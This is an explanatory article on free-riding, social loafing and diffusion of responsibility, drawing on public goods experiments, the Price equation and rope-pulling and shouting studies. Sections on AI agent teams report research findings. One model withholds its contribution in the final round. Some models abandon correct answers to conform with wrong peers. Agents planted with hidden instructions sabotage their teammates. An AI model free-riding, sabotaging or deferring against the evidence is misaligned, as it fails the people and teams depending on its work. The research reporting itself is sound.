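# Free-riding and diffusion of responsibility in groups of autonomous members, and whether tracking contributions can contain them

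## Free-riding, loafing and diffusion of responsibility defined

Free-riding is taking a share of a joint benefit while contributing less than one's part to it, because doing so leaves one better off. Suppose six colleagues write a report under all their names, and one of them hands in a section she has barely checked. Checking it properly would take her 5 hours and save the team 12 hours of later corrections, but her one-sixth share of that saving is only 2 hours. She therefore gains by skipping the check, while the team forgoes a net saving of 7 hours. The figures follow an example in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026), which extends the same reasoning to every team of more than one person. That is too general, because if the check saved more than 30 hours, her share would exceed the 5 hours she spent and checking would be in her own interest.

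This case arises because the members pool their result, each uses her own time to do her work, and each decides how hard to work. If every author sold her own chapter, a careless author would bear the consequences herself. If the team gave her the 5 hours back, she would save nothing by skipping the job, and if a supervisor dictated every hour, she would have no choice to make. From here on, a collective is a group that produces a joint result while its members keep some choice over what they do, and a contributor is a member who does their part.

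According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, members have a reason to hold back when what each receives depends mainly on what the others put in, a member is likely to lose more than they gain by contributing, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. A group can have this problem without any free-riders. If six people write a report together and none of them checks it, the report is poor, but no one has benefited from another member's checking.

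The two classic statements of the problem date from the 1960s. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the first book-length study of it, Mancur Olson argued that the problem gets worse as groups grow, and that a group can counter it by tying private benefits to taking part, as when a trade union offers its members cheaper insurance. In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), Garrett Hardin described shepherds on a shared pasture who each profit from adding animals but together ruin the grazing. His remedy, as quoted in Dagger's *Free Riders*, was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

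### How the three come apart

Social loafing is putting less effort into a pooled task than into the same task done individually, whether or not deliberately. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, traces the research back to Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who measured people pulling ropes and carts. Someone who writes careful memos under her own name but careless paragraphs for a joint report is loafing, even if she believes she tried equally hard on both. A colleague who pads his solo reports and the joint report equally with old text is not loafing, because his effort is the same in both. However, the others make up for what he leaves out of the joint report, and if he counts on that, he is free-riding.

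Diffusion of responsibility occurs when a person who would act if alone fails to act in a group because others could act too. It affects whether people act at all, and hard workers are as prone to it as idle ones. Suppose a report goes to the printer with a wrong figure on its first page, and all six authors notice. Any of them would call the printer if she were the only one who knew, but each assumes that someone else has called. The call would take two minutes, so the wish to save effort hardly explains why nobody makes it.

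Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, offered several reasons for such silences. Witnesses share the pressure to act and any blame for not acting, and a witness who cannot see what the others are doing can believe that one of them is already dealing with it. Darley and Latané had the impression that the students in their experiment who overheard a seizure and did not report it "had not decided not to respond" and were still in conflict about it. Some calculation may still have been involved, because they also thought that a witness had less to lose by not helping when other bystanders were present.

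Psychologists define these terms slightly differently. Shepperd uses "free-rider effect" for cases where people withhold effort because they think the group will manage without it. The belief that the group will succeed or fail whatever a member does is called dispensability. Shepperd distinguishes the free-rider effect from the "sucker effect", in which members slacken to avoid being exploited by others. They may do this out of a sense of fairness, even when they lose by it.

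Kidwell and Bennett (1993), in *Employee Propensity to Withhold Effort*, group shirking, loafing and free-riding together because all three involve withheld effort, and distinguish them mainly by context or reasons. The shared category is enough for a manager who only wants to know how much work is missing, but getting the work done next time also requires knowing why it was withheld. A penalty can change the decision of someone who weighed the consequences of holding back, but it is less effective on someone who never noticed that she was holding back, or who sincerely thought somebody else had made the call.

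### The public goods game

Economists study calculated free-riding with the public goods game, in which players keep money or put it into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) used groups of four. Each player started a round with 20 tokens, and every token put into the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, or 1.6 tokens in total.

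If all four players put in everything, the pot of 80 tokens grows to 128 and each player receives 32. If nobody puts in anything, each keeps 20. If three put in everything and one puts in nothing, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and each player receives 24. The three contributors end with 24 each, while the free-rider, who also kept her 20, ends with 44. The full set of outcomes when each player puts in all or nothing is as follows.

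| Number of contributors | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Whatever the others do, a player who keeps all 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 12, and each of the other three loses 8. If a player contributes g tokens and the four together contribute G, that player ends with 20 − g + 0.4G. Contributing one more token therefore changes the player's own earnings by −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 and the group's by −1 + 1.6 = +0.6. Fehr and Gächter state the general condition as a < 1 < na, where a is what one token returns to each player and n is the number of players. If a were above 1, players would gain by contributing, and if na were below 1, contributions would reduce the group's total earnings and nobody should make them. The unchecked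 section of the report meets the same condition, because an hour of checking returns 0.4 hours to the author who spends it, the same rate as in the game, and 2.4 hours to the team.

The formula also quantifies Olson's point about group size. If the multiplier stays at 1.6 but sixteen people play, a player gets back only 0.1 for each token she contributes, so by keeping all 20 she gives up 2 tokens in earnings instead of 8. This holds for benefits that members divide among themselves, but not for a street lamp, which gives each household the same light when a new neighbour moves in.

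Every token in this game enlarges the pot, and every player can work that out, but free-riding still earns a player more. A member may therefore withhold her work even if she believes it makes a difference. Keeping one's tokens is also the better choice whatever the others do, which is not true in much of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which a person may have reason to avoid paying for a police force that millions of others fund, but might find it worthwhile to join a local patrol if there were no police. The call to the printer is similar, because each author would make it if she were sure that nobody else would.

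Selfish players who reason correctly contribute nothing in any round. When Fehr and Gächter's subjects could not punish one another, their contributions fell towards zero over ten rounds. In the last round, between 53 and 75 percent of them contributed nothing and the rest contributed little.

### Teams of AI agents

Developers often assign one job to a group of AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. Whether such agents free-ride depends partly on payoffs. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave them a choice much like the one facing the author with the unchecked section. An agent could earn a small reward on its own case, or forgo it and pay a fee to uncover a hidden danger in another agent's case. Malenfant scripted the partners' moves and varied the fee and the share of the team's reward that the agent received. OpenAI's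 GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below the cost and always paid when its share was just above it. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9 percent of the decisions where paying reduced its own net reward, although it identified the more profitable option every time Malenfant tested whether it could.

Fable 5 was not consistently altruistic, however. In a version of the game without scripted partners, it had almost stopped paying at a fee of 0.15, even though the team as a whole did better if everyone paid at fees up to 0.30. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports more generous behaviour in an experiment where agents had to make individual sacrifices to avert a collective loss. Even when their partners were scripted so that any contribution was wasted, every model contributed something, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. An AI agent's behaviour therefore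 can't be predicted from the payoffs alone, because it also depends on the model and the set-up.

Researchers have also applied the psychologists' terms to AI, sometimes for a different phenomenon. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, showed models the verdicts of simulated peers who agreed on a wrong answer. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, fell from 100 to 43 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave way. In one setting, the models' private reasoning scored 0.68 for validity, but their final answers scored only 0.23 for accuracy. In many of those runs the model had done the work and then deferred to its peers, which is conformity, not loafing or diffusion of responsibility. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that thirty debating agents produced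 no more variety of answers than one on a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Their measure tracks how much agents repeat one another, so the result would be the same even if all thirty had made a full effort.

### What tracking contributions requires

Accountability tracking means recording what each member did, so that others can compare it with a standard and make the member answer for it. It needs a record, a way to link each entry to a member, a standard, and a consequence. For the shared report, the document's editing history might serve as the record, and log-ins might link each edit to an author. The standard would be what the authors agreed each would contribute, and the consequence could be anything from an awkward conversation to a lost bonus.

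A collective can have some of these without the others. In Fehr and Gächter's game without punishment, players learned only their group's total after each round. If the total was 60, the three contributors could tell that 20 tokens were missing but not who had kept them. In the version with punishment, players saw each individual contribution, but the computer shuffled the order in which the others appeared so that nobody could follow one player from round to round and reputations would stay out of the experiment. Ordinary groups end up in the same position unintentionally whenever identifiability is low, meaning that it is hard to tell a member's output apart from the group's.

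Tokens are also unusually easy to count. An hour of checking leaves no mark in a file, and a section without errors may have been checked carefully or may have had no errors to find. What counts as a full contribution can be just as hard to establish. Everyone in the game knows that it is 20 tokens, but the six authors may disagree in good faith about how much checking a section needs. The call to the printer that nobody made is a harder case still, because even a perfect log would show only that six people did not call, and no standard would identify which of them should have.

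Even correctly identifying who is at fault may change little. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had teams of four AI agents cook soup in a video-game kitchen and gave one agent in each team hidden instructions to disrupt the work. These agents were saboteurs, not free-riders, but their teammates still had to work out who was at fault. When the saboteur left half-finished items on out-of-the-way tables, its teammates eventually singled it out in 97 percent of episodes, but a message both identified it and explained what had gone wrong in only 31 percent. These teams showed no clear recovery. When the saboteur promised one thing and did another, the figures were 90 and 61 percent, and the teams did recover. Because the two kinds of sabotage differed, the comparison cannot prove that the fuller messages caused the recovery. The experimenters had also fixed the saboteur's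 behaviour, so teams could not reform it and could only reorganise around it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out that a group that deters free-riding with penalties replaces one inefficiency with another, more tolerable one, because it spends resources on watching and punishing that it would not need to spend if members contributed willingly. Much of the disagreement over tracking is about which of its four requirements a collective can meet, and whether meeting them justifies the resources used.

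There are four competing views on how to contain free-riding and related problems. One is that a group should make each member's contribution visible, because people work harder when others can identify their output. Another is that it should reward the group's result without tracking individuals, so that every member has a stake in that result. A third is that it should assign each task to one named member, who then can't leave it to someone else. The fourth is that it should rely on commitment, because members who care about the goal or about one another do their part without surveillance.

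## How a selfish strategy spreads through a group

Free-riding can spread in two ways through a group whose members are mostly willing to contribute. Members may copy whoever earns most, which in a public goods game is someone who keeps her tokens. Contributors may also cut back because they see others free-riding, even if they don't envy or imitate anyone. Copying depends on differences in earnings, while cutting back depends on what contributors know or believe about the others, so a measure can stop one without affecting the other.

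### Copying whoever earns most

In a hypothetical example, eight people in two groups of four play the public goods game with Fehr and Gächter's payoffs. Each person contributes either all 20 tokens or none. Group A has three contributors and one free-rider, and Group B has one contributor and three free-riders, so half of the eight contribute. After the round, everyone picks a person from either group to imitate, with a probability proportional to that person's earnings. The arithmetic is the same for social insects or tumour cells, except that strategies spread by reproduction instead of imitation.

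| | Contributors before | Contributors' earnings | Everyone's earnings | Contributors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75% | 3 × 24 = 72 | 116 | 62% |
| Group B | 25% | 1 × 8 = 8 | 92 | 9% |
| Both groups | 50% | 80 | 208 | 38% |

Contributors earned 80 of the 208 tokens, so on average 38 percent of the next round's players will be contributors. Group A had more contributors than Group B, so it earned more and drew imitators. Within each group, however, each free-rider earned 20 tokens more than each contributor.

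The Price equation, which George Price worked out around 1970 to describe natural selection, separates these two effects. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as follows.

Δz̄ = Σ Δqᵢ zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢ Δzᵢ

Here i stands for a group, zᵢ for the share of contributors in it, and qᵢ for the group's share of the whole population. The bar marks the average over everyone, Δ marks a change, and q′ᵢ is the share of the new population that copied someone from group i. The change in the overall share of contributors has two parts. The between-group part comes from some groups attracting more imitators than others, and the within-group part comes from changes in the make-up of each group's imitators.

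Group A's members earned 116 of the 208 tokens, so 55.8 percent of the new population copies one of them. That is 5.8 points more than A's original half, and Group B's share falls by the same amount. The between-group part is therefore 0.058 × 0.75 − 0.058 × 0.25, a gain of 2.9 percentage points for contributors. The within-group part is a loss, because the share of contributors falls by 12.9 points in A and 16.3 points in B. Weighted by 0.558 and 0.442, these losses come to 7.2 points each, or 14.4 in total. Together, the two parts lower the share of contributors by 11.5 points, from 50 to 38.5 percent.

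Suppose instead that the four contributors play in one group and the four free-riders in the other. Each contributor earns 32 tokens and each free-rider 20. The within-group part is zero because each group contains only one type. Contributors earn 128 of the 208 tokens, so their share rises to 62 percent. The people and the rules for payoffs and copying are unchanged, so the reversal comes entirely from how the people are grouped.

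Every player receives 32 tokens times the share of contributors in her group, and a free-rider keeps another 20. Contributors therefore earn more on average only if they are sorted together enough that the average share of contributors is more than 20/32, or 62.5 percentage points, higher in their groups than in free-riders' groups. In the mixed example the gap is 25 points, since the average contributor is in a group with 62.5 percent contributors and the average free-rider is in one with 37.5 percent.

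Random mixing gives the same 25 points in groups of four, because a contributor makes up a quarter of her own group. In groups of forty it gives 2.5 points. If a large population redrew its groups of four at random before every round, the share of contributors would fall from 50 percent to about 38, 27, 17, 9 and then 4 percent over five rounds.

That forecast needed an assumption about regrouping that the equation does not supply. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, whom Frank quotes, dismissed the equation as "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". Frank agrees that it only rewrites the total change and cannot by itself follow a population through many rounds, but he defends it as a way to see what selection contributes. The equation at least shows two things a collective could change, the mixing of its members and the gap in rewards within each group.

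A selfish strategy can spread this way because autonomous members can behave differently from one another, gain privately from doing so and switch strategy. If a rule forced all eight players to contribute, there would be no free-riding to copy. If each group divided its members' final tokens equally, everyone in Group A would have 29 tokens and everyone in Group B 23, and the share of contributors would rise to 53 percent. If nobody could switch strategy, that share would stay at 50 percent whatever anyone earned.

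When contributors and free-riders play in separate groups, the freedom to switch strategies helps contributing spread, because free-riders can copy the contributors, who earn more. But the same freedom can undo this separation. A member of the all-contributor group would earn even more by keeping her tokens, and the other three could then copy her. The outcome also depends on whom members copy. If the players in Groups A and B copied only people in their own group, the share of contributors would fall to 35 percent, because Group A's higher earnings would no longer attract anyone from Group B.

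### Selection among AI agents

People who use AI assistants can imitate one another too, by switching to the model and instructions that worked well for someone else. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 such users. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to devise strategies for three games and turn them into programs. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group (labelled Collective), and half for one that served the agent itself (labelled Selfish).

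The programs played three games. One was a public goods game in which the pot doubled. In another, everyone received a benefit if at least half of the players contributed. In the third, players harvested a shared resource that recovered only if enough of them held back. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and programs saw how many players had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones.

After playing four games, each user compared earnings with one randomly chosen peer and might adopt that peer's model and attitude. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and the largest possible earnings advantage raised that chance only to 73 percent. Willis and colleagues ran this process 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run, and averaged the last 100 generations. They scored welfare from 0 percent for the lowest total earnings the game allowed to 100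 percent for the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Threshold for a shared benefit | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The simulation also occasionally changed a user's attitude at random, so Collective users would have averaged about 50 percent if attitude had not affected earnings. In large groups, selection pushed their share below that level in every game. In groups of four, it still lowered their share in the public goods and threshold games, though by less, and slightly raised it in the shared-resource game. Willis and colleagues think small groups helped Collective users because some groups happened to consist entirely of Collective agents and did much better than the rest.

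Random grouping would probably not have been enough to sustain agents that contributed regardless of what others did. With a doubled pot, unconditional contributors earn as much as free-riders only if the share of contributors is 50 percentage points higher in their groups than in free-riders' groups, and random groups of four give them a gap of only 25 points. Most of the Collective programs, however, responded to what their partners did. In the public goods game, those from Claude and GPT on average behaved roughly as if they contributed whenever at least one of three partners had just done so, while Gemini's were closer to requiring all three. Such programs can stop contributing when their partners give nothing, but one program stopping can also lead others to stop. When Willis and colleagues mixed Collective and Selfish programs from the same model, total earnings for Claude and GPT dropped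 sharply at around 40 percent Collective.

These results describe where imitation would lead if users cared only about earnings. The simulation left out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. The exact figures changed with the strength of selection, but larger groups were still riskier.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* kept the group at six agents and varied the size of the population instead. Each agent started with 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the group paid in less than 120 units, all six agents faced a set risk of losing everything they had kept. An equal share of that target was 2 units per agent per round. The whole group shared the pool and the risk, so an agent that contributed less than the others could expect to end with more than they did, except when missing the target meant certain loss for all.

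The researchers formed groups of six agents from two models at a time, drawn from a set of five, and varied how many seats each model held. They then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would prevail if agents tended to copy those that earned more. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection most favored Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to the other agents in its groups. It often contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. When a group entered the last round needing exactly one more equal share from each agent, Qwen3-235B withheld its contribution in 92 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3-235B agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

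At a 90 percent risk of loss, the selected mix of models reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for a model picked at random. In a population of thirty that formed random groups of six, however, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. This switch appeared in populations as small as seven or eight agents. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen3-235B in both populations. The results also depended on selection being fairly strong and on which other models were included, so the calculation is better evidence about population structure than about these particular models.

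The Price equation explains much of the difference. With only one group, the between-group part is always zero, and an agent that ruins its group can still do better than everyone it is compared with. With several groups, it is also compared with agents from groups that succeeded. For a related reason, large groups weakened the Collective strategies in Willis and colleagues' simulation. Groups of 64 drawn at random from 512 users resemble one another more than groups of four do. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* also cites an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) in which selection acted on the agents' prompts. Individual selection led to defection, while selection between groups kept the prompts prosocial.

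### Cutting back when others coast

Contributors may give less long before anyone has time to copy a better-paid neighbour. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured this tendency in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* by asking 44 students how much of their 20 tokens they would contribute for each possible average contribution, from 0 to 20, by the other three members of their group. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to contribute according to her answers, which could cost her real money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

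Half of the students were conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. Thirteen students, about 30 percent, chose to contribute nothing, whatever the others gave. Another six roughly matched the others' average up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less as it rose further. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and 12 percent of their entries were above the others' average. Most of them were willing to give more when others did, but wanted to give slightly less than the others.

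Contributions can collapse even when members give only slightly less than others do. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, collected the same contribution tables from 140 students and had them play ten rounds in groups that changed every round. In each round, the students stated how much they expected the others to contribute and earned a small bonus for accurate guesses. Based on their tables, 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free-riders. Average contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions.

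This decline might have come from free-riders, growing pessimism or the conditional cooperators themselves. Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to test these explanations. From the students' guesses, they estimated that a player's new expectation was 0.57 times her old one plus 0.42 times what the others had just contributed, plus a small constant. When simulated players formed expectations this way and contributed exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed at around 8 tokens. Pessimism therefore resulted from falling contributions and could not have started the decline. When the simulated players instead used the students' actual tables, contributions declined much as they had in the laboratory.

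Contributions also fell in a simulation without any free-riders. Every player followed the average of the students' tables, contributing 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times what they expected from the others. If these players start at 8 tokens and expect each round to repeat the last, they contribute 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1 tokens in the next three rounds and eventually about 1.7. The students' contributions fell more slowly because they were slow to lower their expectations and gave more than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds. Differences between individuals mattered mainly near the end, when the identical simulated players levelled off but the students kept cutting back.

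Expelling every committed free-rider would therefore have slowed the decline without stopping it. A tracking system that flags only members who give nothing would miss most of the people whose small reductions add up. The students learned only their group's total after each round, but they could react to it without knowing who had held back. A contributor in that position cannot withhold her tokens from a free-rider without also withholding them from everyone else. Punishment can slow the decline by letting her respond to one person.

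### Matching, compensating and leaving

In laboratory tasks that require physical or mental effort, people also respond to particular partners. Kerr (1983), in *Motivation losses in task-performing groups*, demonstrated the sucker effect by having subjects pump air towards a fixed target. As Shepperd describes the experiment, subjects whose capable partner coasted pumped less than subjects who worked alone. To test whether they were simply imitating the partner, Kerr included another condition in which subjects worked for themselves beside a capable person who made little effort. These subjects worked as hard as those who were alone, so people cut back because a partner was living off their work, and not just because they had seen someone being lazy. Kerr found the effect particularly strong in men.

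Subjects with a hard-working partner also pumped less, presumably because the partner's effort made their own seem dispensable. Jackson and Harkins (1985) found the opposite with a shouting task. Shepperd reports that participants who learned that a partner had shouted louder in practice than her lung capacity suggested then shouted louder themselves, even though they believed nobody could identify their own contribution. Such effort matching can raise or lower a group's output. The results probably differ because Kerr's pairs had a target that one strong partner could help them reach, while the shouters could always make more noise. If so, publishing the best members' efforts could motivate their colleagues on open-ended work but encourage free-riding where the group only has to meet a quota.

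Some people work harder when they expect little from a partner. Williams and Karau (1991) called this social compensation and tested it in three experiments, which Shepperd summarises. Subjects with little trust in others put extra effort into a shared task, as did subjects who heard a co-worker say he would not try hard. Subjects who thought their partner lacked ability compensated only if they valued the group's result, and otherwise withheld effort.

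Subjects worked less with Kerr's coasting partner but more with Williams and Karau's unwilling one. The importance of the task explains this difference better than the partner's ability does, because Kerr's partner was capable and so, as far as the subjects knew, was Williams and Karau's. Williams and Karau had told their subjects that the task was related to intelligence, whereas Kerr's subjects pumped air, which is hard to care much about. Similarly, an author who badly wants a joint report to succeed may rewrite a careless colleague's section, while one who doesn't care about the report may let her own section slip as well.

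Doing a free-rider's share of the work keeps the reaction from spreading, but it makes the free-riding harder to see. The report is good, so a manager who looks only at the result has no reason to ask who wrote it. The author who did the extra work also has less time for everything else. Colleagues who copy whoever gets the most for the least effort will copy the free-rider.

Members can also respond by leaving, if the group allows it. Shepperd describes an experiment by Toshio Yamagishi (1988) in which Japanese and American students worked in groups of three and shared their rewards equally. Before each trial, a student could choose to be rewarded for her own performance instead. When leaving cost nothing, students from both countries took this option, and whatever the cost, strong performers left more often than weak ones. Leaving protects contributors from exploitation, but it does not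 produce the all-contributor groups that help contributing to spread, because the strong performers went to work for themselves and the remaining members had weaker partners than before.

Felps, Mitchell and Byington (2006), in *How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, reviewed research on teams with a single persistently negative member, such as one who withholds effort. They argued that teammates may try to change this person's behaviour or push the person out, and that the damage is worse when they lack the power to do either and become defensive. This is a theory drawn from earlier studies, and it does not measure how much one such member harms a team. It fits Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, in which free-riders sped up a decline in contributions that the other players' habits would have caused anyway. The harm one free-rider does therefore depends heavily on what the other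 members can do about it. A member who cannot leave the team, expel the free-rider or influence him can still reduce her own effort.

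## The case for making each member's contribution visible

If people hold back because nobody can tell how much each of them did, a group could restore their effort by recording each contribution, without changing the task, replacing any members or making them like one another. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, gave the best-known argument for this view. They suggested that a member whose output disappears into a total can "hide in the crowd" and avoid blame for slacking. When outputs are pooled, someone who works hard also can't get the credit she deserves.

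The argument also has an economic version. If an experimenter measures only the total noise six people make and credits them equally, shouting louder is like adding a token to the pot in the public goods game, because the person shouting gets only a sixth of the extra approval. Latané and colleagues reasoned that the incentive to perform should be proportional to 1/n in a group of n people. If the experimenter could measure each voice separately, each person would have as much incentive to shout in the group as alone.

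"Many Hands Make Light the Work" calls loafing "a kind of social disease" that extends well beyond the laboratory. On Soviet collective farms, peasants moved from field to field without being responsible for any, but each family could also work a private plot. These plots covered less than 1 percent of the country's farmland and produced 21 percent of the value of its farm output. However, families could do as they liked with what they grew on them, so the plots differed from the collective fields in reward as well as in visibility. Experiments can come closer to varying visibility alone.

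### Lost effort or poor coordination?

The evidence begins with Ringelmann, an engineer who measured how hard people pulled on ropes. He gathered the data in the 1880s, mainly to compare methods of pushing and pulling a load. People pulling alone averaged 63 kg. Three together pulled 160 kg, or 85 percent of three times the solo figure, and eight pulled 248 kg, or 49 percent of the equivalent total. For decades psychologists knew these results only from a short German summary of 1927. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) described his original article, published in French in 1913. Ringelmann attributed the groups' losses to poor coordination, although he knew that motivation might also play a part.

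The psychologist Ivan Steiner also favoured poor coordination as the explanation for the shortfall. Any two people on a rope can pull at slightly different moments or in slightly different directions, so the opportunities for error grow with the number of pairs. Two people form one pair, three form three pairs and eight form 28. Ringelmann's groups of these sizes fell short of their potential by about 9, 29 and 256 kg, which is between 9 and 10 kg per pair. If Steiner was right, everyone may have been pulling as hard as they could, and tracking their contributions would have gained nothing.

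But loafing could produce the same numbers. If everyone eased off by 7 percent for each companion on the rope, groups of two, three and eight would lose 7, 14 and 49 percent of their potential. Ringelmann's groups lost 7, 15 and 51 percent. The two explanations fit equally well because each pair gives both members one companion, so a fixed loss per pair and a fixed loss per companion add up to the same total. To tell them apart, an experimenter had to remove the coordination problem and see whether effort still fell.

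In *The Ringelmann Effect*, Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) first repeated the rope pulling with better equipment. They gave 17 groups of six male students footrests to stop them slipping, and kept the rope taut with a crank so that nobody had to hold up its weight. Pairs pulled at 91 percent of their solo strength, trios at 82 percent and groups of six at 78 percent. Pairs and trios lost slightly more than Ringelmann's had, but the decline almost stopped after the third person, whereas Ringelmann's groups of eight had lost about half their potential. The difference may come from the apparatus, which prevented some of the slipping and crooked pulling. The losses still could not prove that anyone was loafing. Ingham and colleagues mention that even ants pull their prey with less force per ant in groups of three or four, though ants presumably don't care how an experimenter judges their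 effort.

In a further experiment, thirty-six students were tested one at a time, each with five accomplices who posed as fellow subjects. The student stood blindfolded at the front of the rope. Behind him the accomplices made sounds of exertion, and one swayed the rope an inch or two, but none pulled, so the student had no one to coordinate with. No student became suspicious. The students pulled at about 90 percent of their solo strength when they thought one other person was pulling, 85 percent for two, and 86 percent for five.

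Since each student was pulling alone every time, the drop had to come from reduced effort. Latané and colleagues concluded that reduced effort also explained virtually all the loss in the real groups. That is nearly true of trios, where believing they had companions reduced students' pull by 15 percentage points and actually having them reduced it by 18. In groups of six the figures were 14 and 22, so poor coordination could explain more of the loss. The comparison is only rough, because the procedures of the two experiments differed slightly.

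The drop in effort fits the idea of hiding in a crowd better than it fits the 1/n rule. Effort fell a little with the first and second companions and then stopped falling. Under the 1/n rule, it would have halved with one companion and fallen to a sixth with five. A single companion was enough to keep the experimenter from knowing how hard the student had pulled, and more companions could not hide him much better.

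Latané and colleagues noticed a flaw in this experiment. Anyone who was not pulling stood and watched, so a student pulling alone had five spectators, while a student who thought he was pulling with five others had none. Perhaps students tried harder when they had an audience, rather than slacking off in a group.

### Shouting in company

Latané and colleagues measured noise instead of rope pulling. They asked eight groups of six male students to clap or cheer as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time, alone or in groups of two, four or six. Per person, pairs produced 71 percent of the sound pressure that people produced alone, groups of four produced 51 percent, and groups of six produced 40 percent.

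Ordinary acoustics can account for nearly all of this loss, so these figures alone give little reason to think that anyone made less effort. When voices are not synchronised wave for wave, their power adds up, and power is proportional to the square of pressure. Six people shouting at full strength therefore produce only √6, or about 2.4, times the pressure of one person, so each contributes 41 percent of what one person produces alone. The same calculation gives 71 percent for pairs and 50 percent for groups of four.

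Latané and colleagues knew that sound waves could interfere with one another, and that people might face different ways or reach their loudest at different moments. They therefore ran another experiment, with six groups of six students who wore blindfolds and headphones. The headphones played a recording of six people shouting, so nobody could hear himself or the others. On some trials, the recorded instructions led one student to believe that others would shout with him but told everyone else that only he would shout, so he shouted alone without knowing it. All six students stayed in the room throughout, so the size of the audience no longer depended on how many were shouting.

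Students who thought one other person was shouting with them reached 82 percent of the sound pressure they produced alone, and those who thought five others were shouting reached 74 percent. Each student was actually shouting alone, so neither acoustics nor coordination could explain the loss. When students did shout together, they reached 66 percent in pairs and 36 percent in groups of six.

Latané and colleagues attributed half of the groups' total loss to loafing and half to poor coordination. That is about right for pairs, where loafing accounts for 18 of the 34 percentage points lost, but in groups of six it accounts for 26 of 64, or about two-fifths. A manager who measured loafing by comparing a team's output with the sum of what its members could do alone would therefore overestimate it. Even perfect tracking of each member's effort could recover only the part of the loss caused by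 loafing.

### A microphone for each person

These experiments varied how many others people thought were performing with them, which also changed whether anyone could trace a person's output. Either change might have caused the drop. *Identifiability as a Deterrent to Social Loafing* (Williams, Harkins and Latané, 1981) separated the two. In its first experiment, as Shepperd describes it, students again wore blindfolds and headphones and shouted less when they believed that one or five others were shouting with them. The experimenters then gave each student a microphone and said they could now tell how loudly each one shouted on every trial. After that, the students shouted equally loudly whether they thought they were alone, with one other person or with five.

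The students had in fact shouted alone throughout, so the experimenters could measure each voice before they handed out the microphones. The microphones changed the students' belief about the measurement, so a group that keeps a secret record of its members' work should not expect the record itself to make them work harder. The microphones always came in the later part of the session, so practice or tiredness might have affected how loudly people shouted overall, but these seem less likely to have removed the difference between shouting alone and seemingly shouting with others.

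In another experiment, Williams and colleagues led some people to believe that nobody could identify their output even when they shouted alone. They made little effort at every group size. By the usual definition they were not loafing, because they tried no harder alone than in a group. Loafing appeared only when people thought the experimenters could trace their solo shouts but not their group shouts.

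### What 163 comparisons found

*Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993), a meta-analysis, combined the results of 78 studies. The studies yielded 163 effect sizes (d), each of which measures the difference between people's average effort alone and in a group, in standard deviations. A positive figure means that people did less in the group. The mean was 0.44, and 79 percent of the effects were in the expected direction. If effort follows a bell curve, a d of 0.44 means that about 67 percent of people working alone try harder than the average person in a group.

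The size of the effect depended heavily on whether anyone could evaluate a person's work. The last column of this table uses the same bell-curve assumption.

| Whose individual work others could evaluate | d | Solo workers who try harder than the average group member |
|---|---|---|
| Only that of people working alone | 0.59 | 72% |
| That of people working alone and in groups | 0.08 | 53% |
| Neither | −0.12 | 45% |

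Latané and colleagues would have predicted the figure of 0.08. Loafing almost disappeared when others could also evaluate each member's work in the group.

The −0.12 figure is more surprising because it means people worked slightly harder in groups when nobody could evaluate them in either setting. Being in a group evidently does not in itself make people lazy. Much of the group effect psychologists had measured came from comparing people who knew others could assess their work with people who knew others could not.

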